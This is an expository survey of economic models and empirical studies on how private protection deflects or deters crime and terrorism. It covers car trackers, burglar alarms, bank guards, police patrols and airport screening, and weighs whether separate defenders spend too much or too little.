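Defenders can also underinvest when their systems are not connected, because attackers can link separate targets. Pym, Swierzbinski and Williams, in *The Need For Public Policy Interventions in Information Security*, assume that computer criminals know how vulnerable targets are in general but cannot tell which are weakest, so they spread their attacks evenly. More criminals join in as long as the expected reward of an attack exceeds its cost. Because the first to break into a target takes the whole reward, each additional attacker lowers the expected reward for the others, until it only just covers the cost of attacking.

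A target that improves its security makes attacking slightly less profitable everywhere. If enough targets do this, some criminals give up, and all targets benefit. But each target has only a tiny effect on the number of attacks, so it treats that number as given and spends too little. Shavell's model of hidden protection gives the same result, but through thieves' growing effort rather than criminals' competition for rewards.

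In a worked example by Pym and colleagues, a target loses 10 units when a break-in succeeds. A single attack on an unprotected target has a 10% chance of success, and each attack costs the criminal 1% of what a successful attack brings in. Solving their equations gives this comparison for each target.

| | Each target decides alone | Everyone meets a required level |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on protection | About 4.4 | About 4.6 |
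| Attacks per target | About 23 | Almost none |
| Chance of at least one break-in | About 23% | Close to zero |
| Spending plus expected loss | About 6.6 | Under 5 |

If every target spends about 6% more, nearly all the attacks end, because attacking was only just profitable and the extra protection reduces even a lone attacker's reward to his cost. No target would spend more alone, since it would still face about 23 attacks. Pym and colleagues use the example to argue for compulsory minimum standards, and put the saving per target at roughly a quarter.

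Pym and colleagues assume that the number of attacks responds to protection and that criminals cannot pick out weak targets, and their argument needs both assumptions. They show that if the number of attacks does not respond to protection, and targets are not connected, each target already spends the right amount for the group, because extra security at one target has no effect on any other. If criminals can pick out weak targets, as Bachrach and colleagues assume, protecting one target diverts attacks to others. Pym and colleagues acknowledge that attacks may be directed but set this possibility aside to isolate the effect of total effort. Their example therefore describes indiscriminate attacks well, but not a hacker who compares two firms before choosing.

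Attackers also do not always respond to stronger defences by doing less. In *Strategic Cyberwarfare*, Lillethun and Sharma (2024) model a country that attacks another's connected computer systems. Both sides invest without seeing what the other has done, and whichever invests more at a point of entry wins there. Private owners consider only the damage to their own systems. When the defending country has more at stake than the attacker, they therefore invest too little in defence, and a central authority that counted all the damage would do better.

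When the attacker has more at stake, or there are many ways in, central defence can make matters worse. The attacker expects a stronger defence and invests more to overcome it, so the defender spends more without becoming much safer. Hardening can therefore either reduce or increase total attack effort. A criminal who wants an easy profit may find other work, but a government that badly wants access to a particular system may raise its budget.

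### Leaving a threatened place

People can also protect themselves by staying away. In Keohane and Zeckhauser's model, everyone chooses between a place that terrorists might attack and a safe but less convenient one. They might be choosing whether to work downtown or in the suburbs, or whether to fly or drive. Terrorists prefer crowds, so the chance of an attack rises with the number of people who stay. Anyone who leaves therefore makes those who remain safer, but has no reason to count this as a benefit.

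Suppose that an attack would cost each person present $10,000 and that moving to safety costs $600. If everyone stays, the chance of an attack is 10%, so each person expects to lose $1,000 and some move away. The chance falls in proportion to the number who remain. People stop leaving when 60% remain, because the chance of an attack is then 6% and the expected loss from staying is $600, the same as the cost of leaving.

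Everyone is now $600 worse off than without the threat, whether they stay or leave. The group would do better if only 30% stayed. Those people would expect to lose $300 each while the others paid $600, for an average loss of $510. But nobody will volunteer to be among the extra people who leave, because leaving would then cost $600 and staying only $300.

The model also implies that a partly effective government policy may achieve nothing. If better policing cuts the chance of an attack by a quarter at every level of crowding, people return until 80% are present and the chance of an attack is back to 6%, so everyone still loses $600. Keohane and Zeckhauser compare this to widening a congested road, which fills up until driving is no faster than the alternatives. In the example, policing helps only if it cuts the risk by more than 40%, at which point nobody wants to leave. This result depends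 on people being identical. If some would find leaving much harder than others, a partial improvement does help.

In practice, two things could change the conclusion that too few people leave. People may overestimate the risk of terrorism, which would bring the number who leave closer to the optimum. Attackers may also switch targets instead of calling off the attack. Keohane and Zeckhauser note that people who flee one city make it safer for those who stay but may make another city a more likely target. Whether too many or too few people leave then depends on whether we count the second city's losses.

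They draw a related contrast between threats to everyone in a place and threats to one target within it. In both cases, people can reduce their own danger in ways that terrorists can observe, but the effect on their neighbours differs. When the owners of Citigroup Center in New York reinforced it, they may have made an attack on the Chrysler Building more likely. An office worker who leaves Manhattan helps those who stay by making an attack that would hit all of Manhattan less attractive.

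### The direction of the error

The table compares what defenders spend when each decides separately with what would be best for them as a group. "Hidden" protection includes protection that an attacker ignores because he strikes at random. Attack effort is "fixed" if the number of attacks stays the same however well protected the targets are. Targets are "linked" if damage at one can reach another.

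| Protection | Attack effort | Targets | Error by separate defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Fixed | Separate | None (Pym and colleagues) |
| Hidden | Variable | Separate | Too little (Shavell; Pym and colleagues) |
| Hidden | Fixed | Linked | Too little, unless protection is cheap enough that everyone buys it (Kunreuther and Heal) |
| Hidden | Variable | Linked | Too little, for both reasons (Pym and colleagues) |
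| Visible | Fixed | Separate | Too much, unless losses are large enough to justify full protection (Lou and colleagues) |
| Visible | Variable | Separate | Too much if diversion exceeds deterrence, too little if deterrence is larger (Shavell) |
| Visible | Fixed | Linked | Usually too much with weak links and too little with strong ones (de Witte and colleagues; Lou and colleagues) |
| Visible | Variable | Linked | Either; too little when people could leave a threatened place and the attack would not move elsewhere (Keohane and Zeckhauser) |

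## What changes when some targets are worth more than others?

A burglar who faces two similar houses picks the easier one. If one of them holds a famous painting, he may choose that house even if it has better locks. An attacker who wants the largest expected gain multiplies each target's value to him by his chance of success there, and attacks the target with the highest result. That may be the best-protected target, so hardening it doesn't always deflect him.

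Suppose a saboteur can attack one of two chemical plants. Destroying the large plant would do $10 million of damage, and he has a 60% chance of succeeding. Destroying the small one would do $3 million of damage, with an 80% chance of success. He cares only about damage, so he expects $6 million from attacking the large plant and $2.4 million from attacking the small one. The table shows what happens as the large plant's protection improves and the small plant's stays the same.

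| Chance of success at the large plant | Damage he expects there | Plant he attacks | Society's expected loss | Same, if either attack would cost society $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $6 million | Large | $6 million | $6 million |
| 30% | $3 million | Large | $3 million | $3 million |
| 25% | $2.5 million | Large | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| 23% | $2.3 million | Small | $2.4 million | $8 million |

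Cutting the attacker's chance of success at the large plant to 30% halves the expected loss without moving the attack, because $3 million is still more than $2.4 million. Once the chance falls below 24%, the attack moves to the small plant, and the expected loss stays at $2.4 million however much more the large plant spends. That loss falls on the small plant's owners, who previously expected to lose nothing, but it is well below the original $6 million. Deflecting an attack to a less valuable target can therefore benefit society even though it harms the new victim.

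The owners of the large plant still have a reason to overspend. Cutting the saboteur's chance of success there from 25% to 23% saves them $2.5 million but saves society only $100,000, because he attacks the small plant instead. The small plant's owners can then send him back by cutting his chance there from 80% to 76%, and the large plant's owners have to respond.

Society gains little from protecting a target when attackers can switch to another that is almost as valuable. Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, imagines a technology that makes buildings invulnerable to terrorists but costs so much that only buildings of more than 100 storeys use it. If terrorists switch to buildings of 99 storeys, the owners of the tallest buildings are much safer, but society is hardly safer.

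Deflection can also do harm if the attacker and society value the targets differently. In the table's last column, a successful attack on either plant would release the same gas over the same town, at a cost of $10 million. The saboteur still values the large plant at 10 and the small one at 3, perhaps because the large one is famous. Hardening the large plant reduces the expected loss until he switches to the small plant, where he has an 80% chance of success. The expected loss then jumps to $8 million, more than if the large plant had not been hardened. Bier similarly worries that terrorists might respond to better protection by switching to attacks that bring them less publicity but kill more people.

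None of this applies if the saboteur can attack both plants. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) gives an example with two targets, where an attacker with one attack hits the less protected target and an attacker with two attacks hits both. In the second case, protecting one target doesn't put the other in more danger.

### One defender with many targets

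A defender who is responsible for every target can choose where to send the attacker. The University of Chicago's *Strategic Adjustment Activity* (2019) is a classroom game about this choice. A defender divides 100 units of protection among four targets, and each unit placed on a target lowers the chance of a successful attack there by one percentage point. The attacker sees the division and picks one target.

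In one version, the targets are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points to the defender, while the attacker earns 10 points for destroying any of them. If the defender gives each target 25 units, the attacker has no reason to prefer one over another, and a random choice costs the defender about 1.9 points on average. If the defender instead takes one unit from the least valuable target and shares it among the rest, the attacker always attacks the least valuable target, and the expected loss falls to 0.76 points.

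In the other version, every target is worth 2.5 points to the defender, but they are worth 4, 8, 12 and 16 to the attacker. Moving the attack to a target the attacker values less does not help in itself, because the defender loses 2.5 points wherever an attack succeeds. This division is close to the best available:

| Value to the attacker | Units of protection | Chance of success | Points the attacker expects |
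|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 4.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 92% | 7.4 |
| 12 | 39 | 61% | 7.3 |
| 16 | 53 | 47% | 7.5 |

The attacker chooses the best-protected target, which is what the defender wants, since an attack there is the least likely to succeed. The expected loss is about 1.2 points, compared with 1.9 if the defender splits the units evenly. If the defender put all 100 units on the most attractive target, the attacker would instead destroy the target worth 12 for certain, and the defender would lose 2.5 points.

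To find this division, the defender starts with the target that offers the attacker the most and protects it until it is no more attractive than the next best. The defender then protects those two together until they match the third, and so on until the units run out. The target worth 4 gets nothing because the attacker still has better options after the defender has used every unit.

Real defenders rarely know what each target is worth to an attacker. Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), who developed the mathematics behind Bier's report, assume that the defender can only estimate these values. They still find that it can be best to leave some targets undefended, and that a defender may prefer a target to be more vulnerable even when extra protection is free. The last column of the plant example shows why. Someone responsible for both plants would stop at 25%, because any further protection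 sends the saboteur to a plant where he is much more likely to succeed.

Bier applies the argument to American counterterrorism grants, which guaranteed every state 0.75% of the total. She argues that it may be best to add little protection in smaller states, since money spent there is unavailable for likelier targets and could even push attacks towards those targets. A programme meant for the highest-risk cities also spread to less likely targets, growing from seven cities to 80 within about a year. She also suggests that occasional small or moderate attacks could mean a defence is working. That is possible, but a government could use the same argument to excuse almost any failure short of a catastrophe.

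The number of targets matters as well as their value. Bier compares a capital city's water system with the many small systems that serve a country's towns. Even if a terrorist is as likely to attack one of the small systems as the large one, the chance of an attack on any particular town is tiny. Protecting every town would cost far more than it saved, so the defender should protect the capital's system or none at all. When there are too many valuable targets to protect, Bier recommends making attacks harder to carry out, for example through intelligence work that catches plots early.

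A government also has to divide its budget between attackers and other dangers. In *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007), a defender who spends on both threats does best when the last dollar spent on each brings the same benefit. Zhuang and Bier note that Robert Powell reached a similar result in 2007, in a model where the attacker sees the defences before acting. The benefit is hard to estimate because terrorists, unlike hurricanes, respond to protection.

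### Attackers who try harder

As in Lillethun and Sharma's model of cyberwarfare, attackers may respond to stronger defences by trying harder. Zhuang and Bier show when this happens. In one of their examples, an attack does damage with probability

a / (10 × (a + d + 1)),

where a is the attacker's effort and d is the defender's spending. Each unit of effort costs the attacker 1. Suppose that the damage is worth 500 to him. If the target has no protection, he puts in about 6.1 units of effort and has an 8.6% chance of success. If the defender spends 11.5, he doubles his effort to 12.5, and his chance falls only to 5%. It would have fallen to 3.3% if he had kept his effort the same. Beyond that point, more protection discourages him, and he gives up once the defender spends 49.

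If the damage is worth less than 40 to the attacker, extra protection never makes him try harder. A defender is therefore most likely to overestimate what modest protection will achieve when the target is among the most valuable.

When there are two targets, the attacker's values can matter more than the defender's. In another of Zhuang and Bier's examples, the first target is worth 200 to the defender and 100 to the attacker. If this were the only target, the defender would spend 1 unit protecting it from terrorism and nothing protecting it from natural disasters. Zhuang and Bier then add a second target, worth 150 to the defender but 3,000 to the attacker. The attacker now ignores the first target, so the defender protects it only from natural disasters and spends the counterterrorism money on the second.

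This happens because each extra unit of effort is harder for the attacker to supply than the last, so effort spent on one target makes attacking the other harder. If every unit were equally hard to supply and he had no budget limit, he would decide about each target separately, and protecting one would not deflect attacks to the other. Deflection in this model therefore depends on the attacker having limited resources, such as money, people or time.

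### Do those with the most to lose protect themselves?

*"Eggshell" Victims, Private Precautions, and the Societal Benefits of Shifting Crime* (Mikos, 2006) argues that separate owners often send attackers where they will do less harm, even though the owners have no reason to aim for that. Eggshell victims are people who suffer unusually badly from a crime, such as a widow whose stolen ring was her husband's. People who would suffer most have the most reason to buy protection, so the crimes they deflect should tend to fall on people who would suffer less. The owner's attachment to a ring doesn't increase what a burglar gets for it, so he has no reason to seek out eggshell victims or to give up when they protect themselves.

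Mikos imagines a town with 100 households and ten burglaries a year. A burglary costs the victim $30,000 if it hits one of the ten "eggshell" households and $10,000 if it hits one of the other 90. An alarm costs $1,500, and burglars avoid any house that has one. Each eggshell household expects to lose $3,000 without an alarm, so it buys one. The other households don't buy alarms, because each expects to lose $1,000, or $1,111 once the burglaries shift to them.

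The ten burglaries still happen, but their expected cost falls from $120,000 to $100,000. After paying $15,000 for alarms, the town is $5,000 better off. The eggshell households gain a total of $15,000, and the other 90 lose a total of $10,000.

This result depends on the price of an alarm. At $2,500, the eggshell households would still buy alarms, but the town would spend $25,000 to save $20,000. Mikos accepts that people may buy too much protection of this kind, but he claims that shifting crime wastes less than most economists and lawyers assume, because they treat every victim's loss as the same.

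Low-harm households may also buy protection after eggshell households do, as the neighbour did with window bars. In Mikos's second example, nine of ten people each expect to lose $50, too little to justify a precaution that costs $51. The tenth has more to lose and buys it, which raises the expected loss for each of the others to about $55, so they all buy it too. As with the two houses, this may not be a bad outcome if burglars then give up.

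His argument is weaker when the people who would suffer most cannot afford protection. Suppose ten rich households in the town would each lose $20,000 in a burglary and ten poor ones would each lose $30,000, perhaps because a thief would take the tools they need for work. The other 80 would each lose $10,000. The rich buy alarms at $1,500 each, but the poor cannot afford them. The expected cost of the ten burglaries falls from $130,000 to about $122,000, so the rich have spent $15,000 on alarms and reduced the town's losses by less than $8,000. Each poor household's expected loss rises from $3,000 to about $3,300.

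Mikos argues that this problem is limited because the poor have less to steal, so burglars turned away from one rich house will usually choose another. Baumann and Friehe (2012), in *Private Protection against Crime when Property Value is Private Information*, cite American figures that fit poorly with this. Households with incomes between $15,000 and $25,000 suffered 32.8 burglaries per thousand, compared with 16.7 for those with at least $75,000. These figures show that having less to steal does not keep burglars away, but they don't prove that richer households' alarms sent burglars to poorer households, which may simply be nearer to more burglars.

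Mikos also points out, correctly, that deflected crimes need not fall on the most vulnerable of the poor. But in the example with rich and poor households, the town loses even though the burglaries are spread evenly over everyone without an alarm. His best reply is that almost anyone can afford some precautions, such as a door lock or a steering-wheel lock for about $20. His argument is more convincing for cheap protection like this than for alarm systems that can cost $10,000 or more.

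### Protection as a clue to value

Burglars can see a camera above the door of a house but usually not what is inside. If only people with valuable property buy cameras, a camera is a sign that the house is worth robbing. Baumann and Friehe model thieves who know only which houses have visible protection and must guess what each house contains.

Suppose houses with cameras hold $10,000 of property on average and houses without them hold $3,000. A thief steals 80% of the property in an unprotected house but only 40% in a protected one. He can expect $2,400 from an unprotected house and $4,000 from a protected one, so the protected houses attract more thieves per house. If cameras cut that share to 20%, he would expect only $2,000 from a protected house, and more thieves would go to the unprotected ones.

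When protected houses attract more thieves, owners buy too little protection even though the total number of thieves is fixed. If another household installs a camera, it joins the group thieves prefer, so each house already in that group faces fewer thieves. The remaining unprotected houses face more, but the benefit to the protected group is larger. The new buyer has no reason to consider either effect. In the case where cameras cut the thief's share to 20%, diverting thieves to other houses is the stronger effect and owners buy too much, as in models where thieves know what each house contains.

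An attacker's ignorance also changes what a single defender should reveal. Bier finds that a defender should generally announce protection, because doing so can steer an attacker towards less damaging targets. But her model assumes the attacker already knows what each target is worth to him. If he has to work that out from the defences, the defender may do better to hide them or to protect something worthless as a decoy. Computer security staff similarly set up "honey pots", machines that look valuable to hackers but contain nothing worth stealing.

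## Did attacks move when cars, embassies and airports were protected?

Shavell's theory predicts that a protective device can help or harm people who don't have it, depending on whether thieves can tell who does. Lojack, a system for recovering stolen cars, comes close to testing this because it was sold differently in the United States and Mexico. Installers hide a small radio transmitter in a different place in different cars. When an owner reports a theft, an operator switches the transmitter on remotely and the police follow its signal. In American cities, thieves could not tell which cars had Lojack. In Mexico, for several years, only certain new Ford models had it, and Ford's dealers advertised which ones.

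### A few hidden trackers in American cities

Lojack went on sale in Massachusetts in 1986 and had reached 12 American markets by the end of 1994. Each launch needed the cooperation of the local police, so cities got the system at different times. This let Ayres and Levitt compare cities with and without it. *Lojack*, a set of lecture slides on the study, describes data on 57 cities of more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994, including local economic conditions, policing and the age of the population.

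After Lojack arrived, car theft fell sharply in central cities and more modestly in the rest of the state. The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) reports that theft rates fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Lojack may not have caused all of these declines, because crime was changing quickly in those years for other reasons. Ayres and Levitt estimate that every three Lojacks in a central city prevented one theft a year.

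That is a large effect for a device that only about 2% of cars in a city had five years after its launch there. The reason is probably that many professional thieves deliver cars to a chop shop, a workshop that takes stolen cars apart and sells the pieces, and a single hidden transmitter can lead the police there. If 3% of cars have Lojack, a shop that handles 50 stolen cars a year has a 78% chance of receiving at least one car with Lojack, and a shop that handles 100 has a 95% chance. In Los Angeles alone, Lojack led to the break-up of 53 chop shops.

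Thieves do not seem to have gone elsewhere. Theft also fell outside the central cities, and rates of other crimes barely changed.

Almost all of the benefit of Lojack went to people who had not paid for it. Police recover 95% of stolen cars with Lojack and roughly 60% of stolen cars overall, and the average loss from a theft is about $1,000 with the device and $4,000 without it. If a car has a 3% chance of being stolen in a year, Lojack saves its owner about $90 a year. If every three devices also prevent one $4,000 theft a year, each device saves other people about $1,300 a year, and the owner gets around 6% of the total savings.

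Ayres and Levitt similarly estimate in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* that buyers received less than a tenth of the social benefit. In high-crime areas, the benefit of one more Lojack was as much as 15 times its cost. Drivers with theft insurance had even less reason to buy one, since the insurer bore most of the loss. Insurers' discounts for Lojack were far too small to make up the difference. Drivers therefore bought too few, as Shavell's model predicts for hidden protection.

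### The same tracker in Mexican Fords

Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, studied what happened when thieves knew which cars were likely to have Lojack. The Mexican company that sold the device made Ford its only customer for a fixed period. From 2001, Ford installed Lojack free in selected new models, eventually nine, in four states that include Mexico City and Guadalajara. The cars carried no stickers, but anyone who had seen the publicity could recognise the models.

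Mexican insurers record the model, age and location of every insured car that their customers report stolen. Gonzalez-Navarro combined these records for 1999 to 2004 with sales figures for each model in each state. He compared each group of cars with its own earlier record, allowing for the trend in each state. The usual method, comparing states that had Lojack with states that didn't, is misleading if thefts move between them. If 20 thefts move from a state with Lojack to one without it, the difference between them changes by 40 although the total stays the same.

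| Cars | Thefts a year before Lojack | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Lojack models in states with Lojack | 247 | 119 fewer (48%) |
| The same models in other states | 42 | 22 more (52%) |
| Other models in states with Lojack | 3,873 | 298 fewer (8%), but could be chance |
| Other models in other states | 824 | 42 more (5%), but could be chance |

The 22 extra thefts are 18% of the 119 that Lojack prevented, and they were concentrated in nearby states. The risk of theft for these models rose by 156% in states whose capitals are within 320 km of a Lojack state's capital, while the change in more distant states was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Gonzalez-Navarro attributes this pattern to the trade in stolen parts, because a workshop that needs parts for a particular Ford model can get them from the same model stolen in the next state, but not from a different model.

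The 18% figure is less certain than it looks, since it covers only the movement that the data could establish. An earlier draft, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro 2008), reported that most of the prevented thefts had reappeared in neighbouring states, and the published estimates don't rule this out. If Lojack also caused the 42 extra thefts of other models in other states, it displaced 64 thefts, or just over half of those it prevented. But if it also caused the 298 fewer thefts of other models in the Lojack states, it did far more good than harm.

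Much of the contrast with the United States arises because American thieves couldn't tell which cars had Lojack. They ran the same small risk with any car and could reduce it only by stealing fewer, whereas Mexican thieves could take a different model or work in a different state. The comparison isn't a clean experiment, however, because the countries' markets for stolen cars differ and so did the share of cars with Lojack. About 2% of cars in the American cities had it, compared with every new Ford of the selected models in the four Mexican states.

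Even among the Mexican Fords, hidden protection had its usual effect of deterring thefts of unprotected cars too. After the first year, owners had to pay about $100 a year to keep the recovery service, and only 60% did. Thieves could not tell who had stopped paying. The risk of theft was 51% lower than before in a car's first year on the road and still 44% lower in its second, so owners who dropped the service kept most of the benefit without paying.

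Older evidence from Britain also suggests that car thieves move on when they can see protection. Collett-Schmitt describes a Home Office study of steering-column locks, which only some new cars had in 1969 but all had by 1973. Over those years, new cars' share of thefts fell while total vehicle thefts rose. The Home Office researchers concluded that thieves had turned to cars without locks. That may well be true, but deflection only moves thefts, so something else must have raised the total.

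### Alarms, stronger windows and bank guards

Burglars can see that a house has an alarm when there is a sign outside. Collett-Schmitt compared 219 American counties in 2002 and found that burglary was about 0.46% lower for each extra percentage point of homes with alarms. She contrasts this with Ayres and Levitt's finding that each extra percentage point of cars with Lojack reduced theft by 7% or more, and suggests that alarms prevent so little burglary because they divert burglars to other houses.

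The 0.46% fall should be compared with about 1%, not 7%. If alarms stopped every burglary at the houses that had them and moved none elsewhere, an extra percentage point of alarmed homes would reduce burglary by only about 1%. Lojack can exceed this because it also protects cars that don't have it. The smaller fall for alarms could mean that about half of the burglaries moved, or that alarms stop only about half of burglaries at the houses that have them. The estimate is also rough, because nobody had counted the alarms and Collett-Schmitt had to infer their number from security companies' sales.

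She then looked for diversion in the discounts that home insurers in Illinois gave customers with alarms. An insurer with many customers is more likely to cover the neighbour whom the burglar tries next, so it should offer a smaller discount. The 38 insurers followed this pattern on average, but the effect was too uncertain to establish for each company. This method can find evidence of diversion without observing burglars, but it relies on insurers setting their discounts with diversion in mind.

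More direct evidence shows less movement. *The Bounty of Buffers* (Lee and McCrie, 2024) used burglary reports and alarm permits to compare houses with alarms, a zone immediately around them and a control zone farther out. Alarms greatly reduced burglary, and nearby houses became safer too. A burglar who sees several alarms on a street may avoid the whole street. But he may go to another part of town instead, and a comparison of neighbouring zones would miss that.

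Another weakness of alarm studies is that people who buy alarms may differ from those who don't. A study of a Dutch rule largely avoids this problem, because since 1999 the rule has required burglary-proof windows and doors in every new home, whatever the owner would have chosen. *Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime?* (Vollaard and van Ours, 2011) found that the rule cut the yearly risk of burglary in new homes from 1.1% to 0.8%, a fall of 26%.

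Burglars did not turn to stealing bicycles or to stealing from cars. The working-paper version of *Does Regulation of Built-In Security Reduce Crime?* reports signs that burglars avoided older homes right beside the new ones, even though the older homes were easier to break into. The evidence on whether older homes elsewhere were burgled more was ambiguous.

Bank robbers moved much more. *The Race Between Deterrence and Displacement* (Maheshri and Mastrobuoni, 2019) uses data on every registered bank branch in Italy from 2000 to 2009, including its location, its robberies, and when it hired and dismissed guards. The average branch had a 7% chance of an attempted robbery each year, so there were enough attempts to study closely. The guards stood outside in uniform during business hours, where robbers could easily see them.

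Hiring a guard reduced a bank branch's risk of robbery by 35 to 40%. More than half of the robberies averted there moved to nearby branches without guards, while robberies did not increase at nearby branches with guards. Robbers therefore behaved much like the burglar choosing between two houses. Shifts between targets may be easier to track for bank robberies than for burglaries, because a town has thousands of houses but only a few banks.

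### Police patrols and the streets around them

Criminologists have studied displacement mostly by looking at crime near places where the police concentrate their efforts. Maheshri and Mastrobuoni cite two reviews of this research, by Anthony Braga in 2005 and by Kate Bowers and colleagues in 2011. Both found little displacement and more evidence that nearby places became safer too, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. This can happen because offenders don't know exactly where the extra policing ends, or because the police arrest people who would also have offended a few streets away.

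The reviews' findings depend on how well researchers guessed where offenders would go. Researchers usually look for displaced crime in a ring of streets around the policed area, but offenders may go elsewhere. Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues point out in *Does crime just move around the corner?* that researchers had often overlooked such measurement problems, and they designed a controlled study specifically to look for displacement and diffusion.

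A study may also find no evidence of displacement because its sample is too small to detect any. When police in Buenos Aires stationed officers full time on certain blocks, vehicle theft there fell by 75%. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky, who measured the fall, found little sign of extra thefts on unprotected blocks. Donohue and colleagues later reanalyzed the data and found some signs of displacement, but concluded that there was too little data to be sure.

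In 2016 the Colombian city of Bogotá ran an experiment large enough to reduce this problem. It doubled police patrols and improved city services on high-crime streets, relying on the consensus that such programmes also help nearby streets. For *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (2021), Blattman, Green and colleagues worked with the city to assign 1,919 streets at random to get better services, eight months of extra patrols, both or neither. The patrols made six visits a day of about 15 minutes each, according to CEBCP's *Micro Places*, part of a database of policing research.

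The number of streets in a study matters because displaced crime can spread thinly. Suppose that extra patrols prevent ten crimes on one street and that all ten move to 20 streets nearby. The city is no safer, but each of those streets has only half a crime more on average, too small a change to distinguish from chance. A study of a few dozen streets could easily find that the patrols worked and displaced no crime. With nearly two thousand streets, the small changes add up to a measurable total.

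In the 2019 version of the study, Blattman and colleagues report modest and uncertain falls in crime on the treated streets, while crime, especially property crime, moved to nearby streets. They could rule out a total reduction in crime of more than about 2 to 3% from the two policies. Homicide and rape appeared to fall by 5% across the city, although the evidence was only suggestive. One explanation they offer is that state presence deters crimes of passion more easily than calculated ones. A thief may look for a street without police before acting, but someone who attacks in a fit of temper doesn't.

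Calculated crime doesn't always move, though. *The Deterrent Effect of Surveillance Cameras on Crime* (Gómez, Mejía and Tobón, 2019) studied a programme in Medellín, also in Colombia, that placed street cameras almost at random. Crime fell where the cameras went up, and safety in surrounding places didn't change. Arrests also fell, and the cameras hadn't made the authorities any better at monitoring the streets, so the drop in crime came from offenders who saw the cameras and held back.

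### Metal detectors and fortified embassies

Terrorists can choose from more targets and methods of attack than burglars can. In January 1973, American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors, and the United States later spent heavily on fortifying its embassies. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) examined these and four other policies using quarterly counts from 1968 to 1988 of transnational terrorist attacks, which involve more than one country.

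They separated the attacks by type, such as skyjackings, other hostage-takings and assassinations. Their statistical model, a vector autoregression, predicts the number of attacks of each type in a quarter from the numbers of every type in earlier quarters. They added a variable that switches on when a policy begins, to test whether each count settled at a new level afterward. When one type of attack gets harder, another type is a substitute if it becomes more common, and a complement if both become less common.

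Enders and Sandler found that protection reduced some kinds of attack and increased others. After airports installed metal detectors, skyjackings fell and so did attacks on diplomats, perhaps because it was harder to carry weapons on planes. Assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking rose. Fortifying embassies reduced barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside, but in the long run it increased assassinations. Terrorists who could no longer get into an embassy could still attack diplomats when they left it.

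In *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism*, Sandler, Enders and Cauley (1990) also found that metal detectors reduced skyjackings but increased other hostage-taking, and that international agreements against terrorism had no visible effect. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) compared metal detectors with embassy security, tougher American laws and the 1986 air strike on Libya, and judged the detectors the most successful, so a policy that deflects some attacks can still be worth having.

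The number of attacks doesn't measure how much harm a policy prevented. According to an article by the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that terrorists who bypassed protected buildings to attack people may have carried out fewer attacks but harmed more people.

We also learn little from the embassy evidence about competition between defenders, because the United States was responsible for both the buildings and the diplomats, just as the landlord was responsible for both houses.

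Mathews and Lowenberg cite later research, published by Patrick Brandt and Todd Sandler in 2010, which found that as governments protected their officials and soldiers better, terrorists increasingly attacked businesses and private individuals, who had no say in how governments spent their security budgets. Protection may not be the only reason for this shift. Sandler and Enders also linked the greater deadliness of terrorism after the Cold War to the rise of religious groups and amateurs, who may have chosen civilians for reasons unrelated to protection.

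Attacks might also move between countries. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, rich countries tightened security at home, and economists warned that terrorists would instead attack rich countries' citizens and property in places that could afford less protection. This is harder to test than a switch from skyjacking to kidnapping, because the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq exposed many Western soldiers and contractors to attack in the same years. Attacks on them could have risen even if security at home had not changed.

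A systematic review summarised by Public Safety Canada, a government department, found almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism policies. It concluded that metal detectors reduce hijackings but described a shift to other attacks only as possible. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime policies, rates airport screening "Promising" for reducing hijackings, but the rating doesn't account for any shift to other attacks. Enders and Sandler had no comparison group of similar countries without metal detectors, so other changes in early 1973 could have affected their results.

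### Movement that studies can miss

Whether a study finds displacement can depend on the area it covers. Gonzalez-Navarro would have found none if he had studied only the four states with Lojack, because thefts of other models did not rise there. The extra thefts were across the state border, farther away than the ring of streets covered in a typical policing study. They were also easy to see because they fell on a small group of cars. An extra 22 thefts are obvious among 42, but would have been a rise of about half a percent in the 3,873 yearly thefts of other models in the Lojack states.

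Attackers may also take time to adapt. Bogotá's extra patrols lasted eight months, which may be long enough for a street thief to move to another street, but a terrorist group may need years to learn a new method. Enders and Sandler's data covered two decades, long enough to show the rise in assassinations after embassies became harder to enter.

An attacker who changes method can disappear from the data. A study of car theft, for example, would count a thief who turned to fraud as deterred. Gonzalez-Navarro checked for such switching using conviction figures. In the Lojack states, convictions for kidnapping and drug offences did not change, while convictions for theft rose by about 10%. That rise could be due to chance, to thieves who had switched to stealing other things, or to car thieves whom Lojack had helped to catch.

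These problems mostly lead researchers to underestimate displacement, but they can also overestimate it. If thefts were already rising in a neighbouring area, a researcher may wrongly blame the rise on protection next door, as the Home Office study perhaps did with steering locks. Protection can also make the comparison area safer, which is called diffusion of benefits. The difference between the two areas then shrinks, and the protection looks less effective than it was.

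### Did defenders spend too much?

To show overinvestment as well as deflection, a researcher needs to know what the protection cost and what the defenders would have lost with less of it. Few of the researchers tried to estimate these amounts. Ayres and Levitt made the most complete estimate and found that drivers spent too little on protection.

The Mexican programme did not start a race to protect cars, even though it sent thieves to other people's cars. The selected Fords did not gain market share, and Ford, which was cutting costs, ended the programme in 2006. Drivers apparently would not choose a car because thieves avoided it. This is less surprising if they had insurance, because the insurer would then bear most of the loss from a theft.

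Maheshri and Mastrobuoni come closest to measuring overinvestment. They used their estimates to simulate different numbers of guards in each local banking market, and found that hiring guards was unlikely to benefit society in most of Italy. In some dense cities, requiring a guard at every branch could be worthwhile because robbers would have no unguarded branch nearby. In their theory, the same market can settle on too many guards or too few, since a guard is worth more to a bank when its neighbours have them. They therefore prefer rules that require or restrict guards to a tax, which might not get all the banks to change together.

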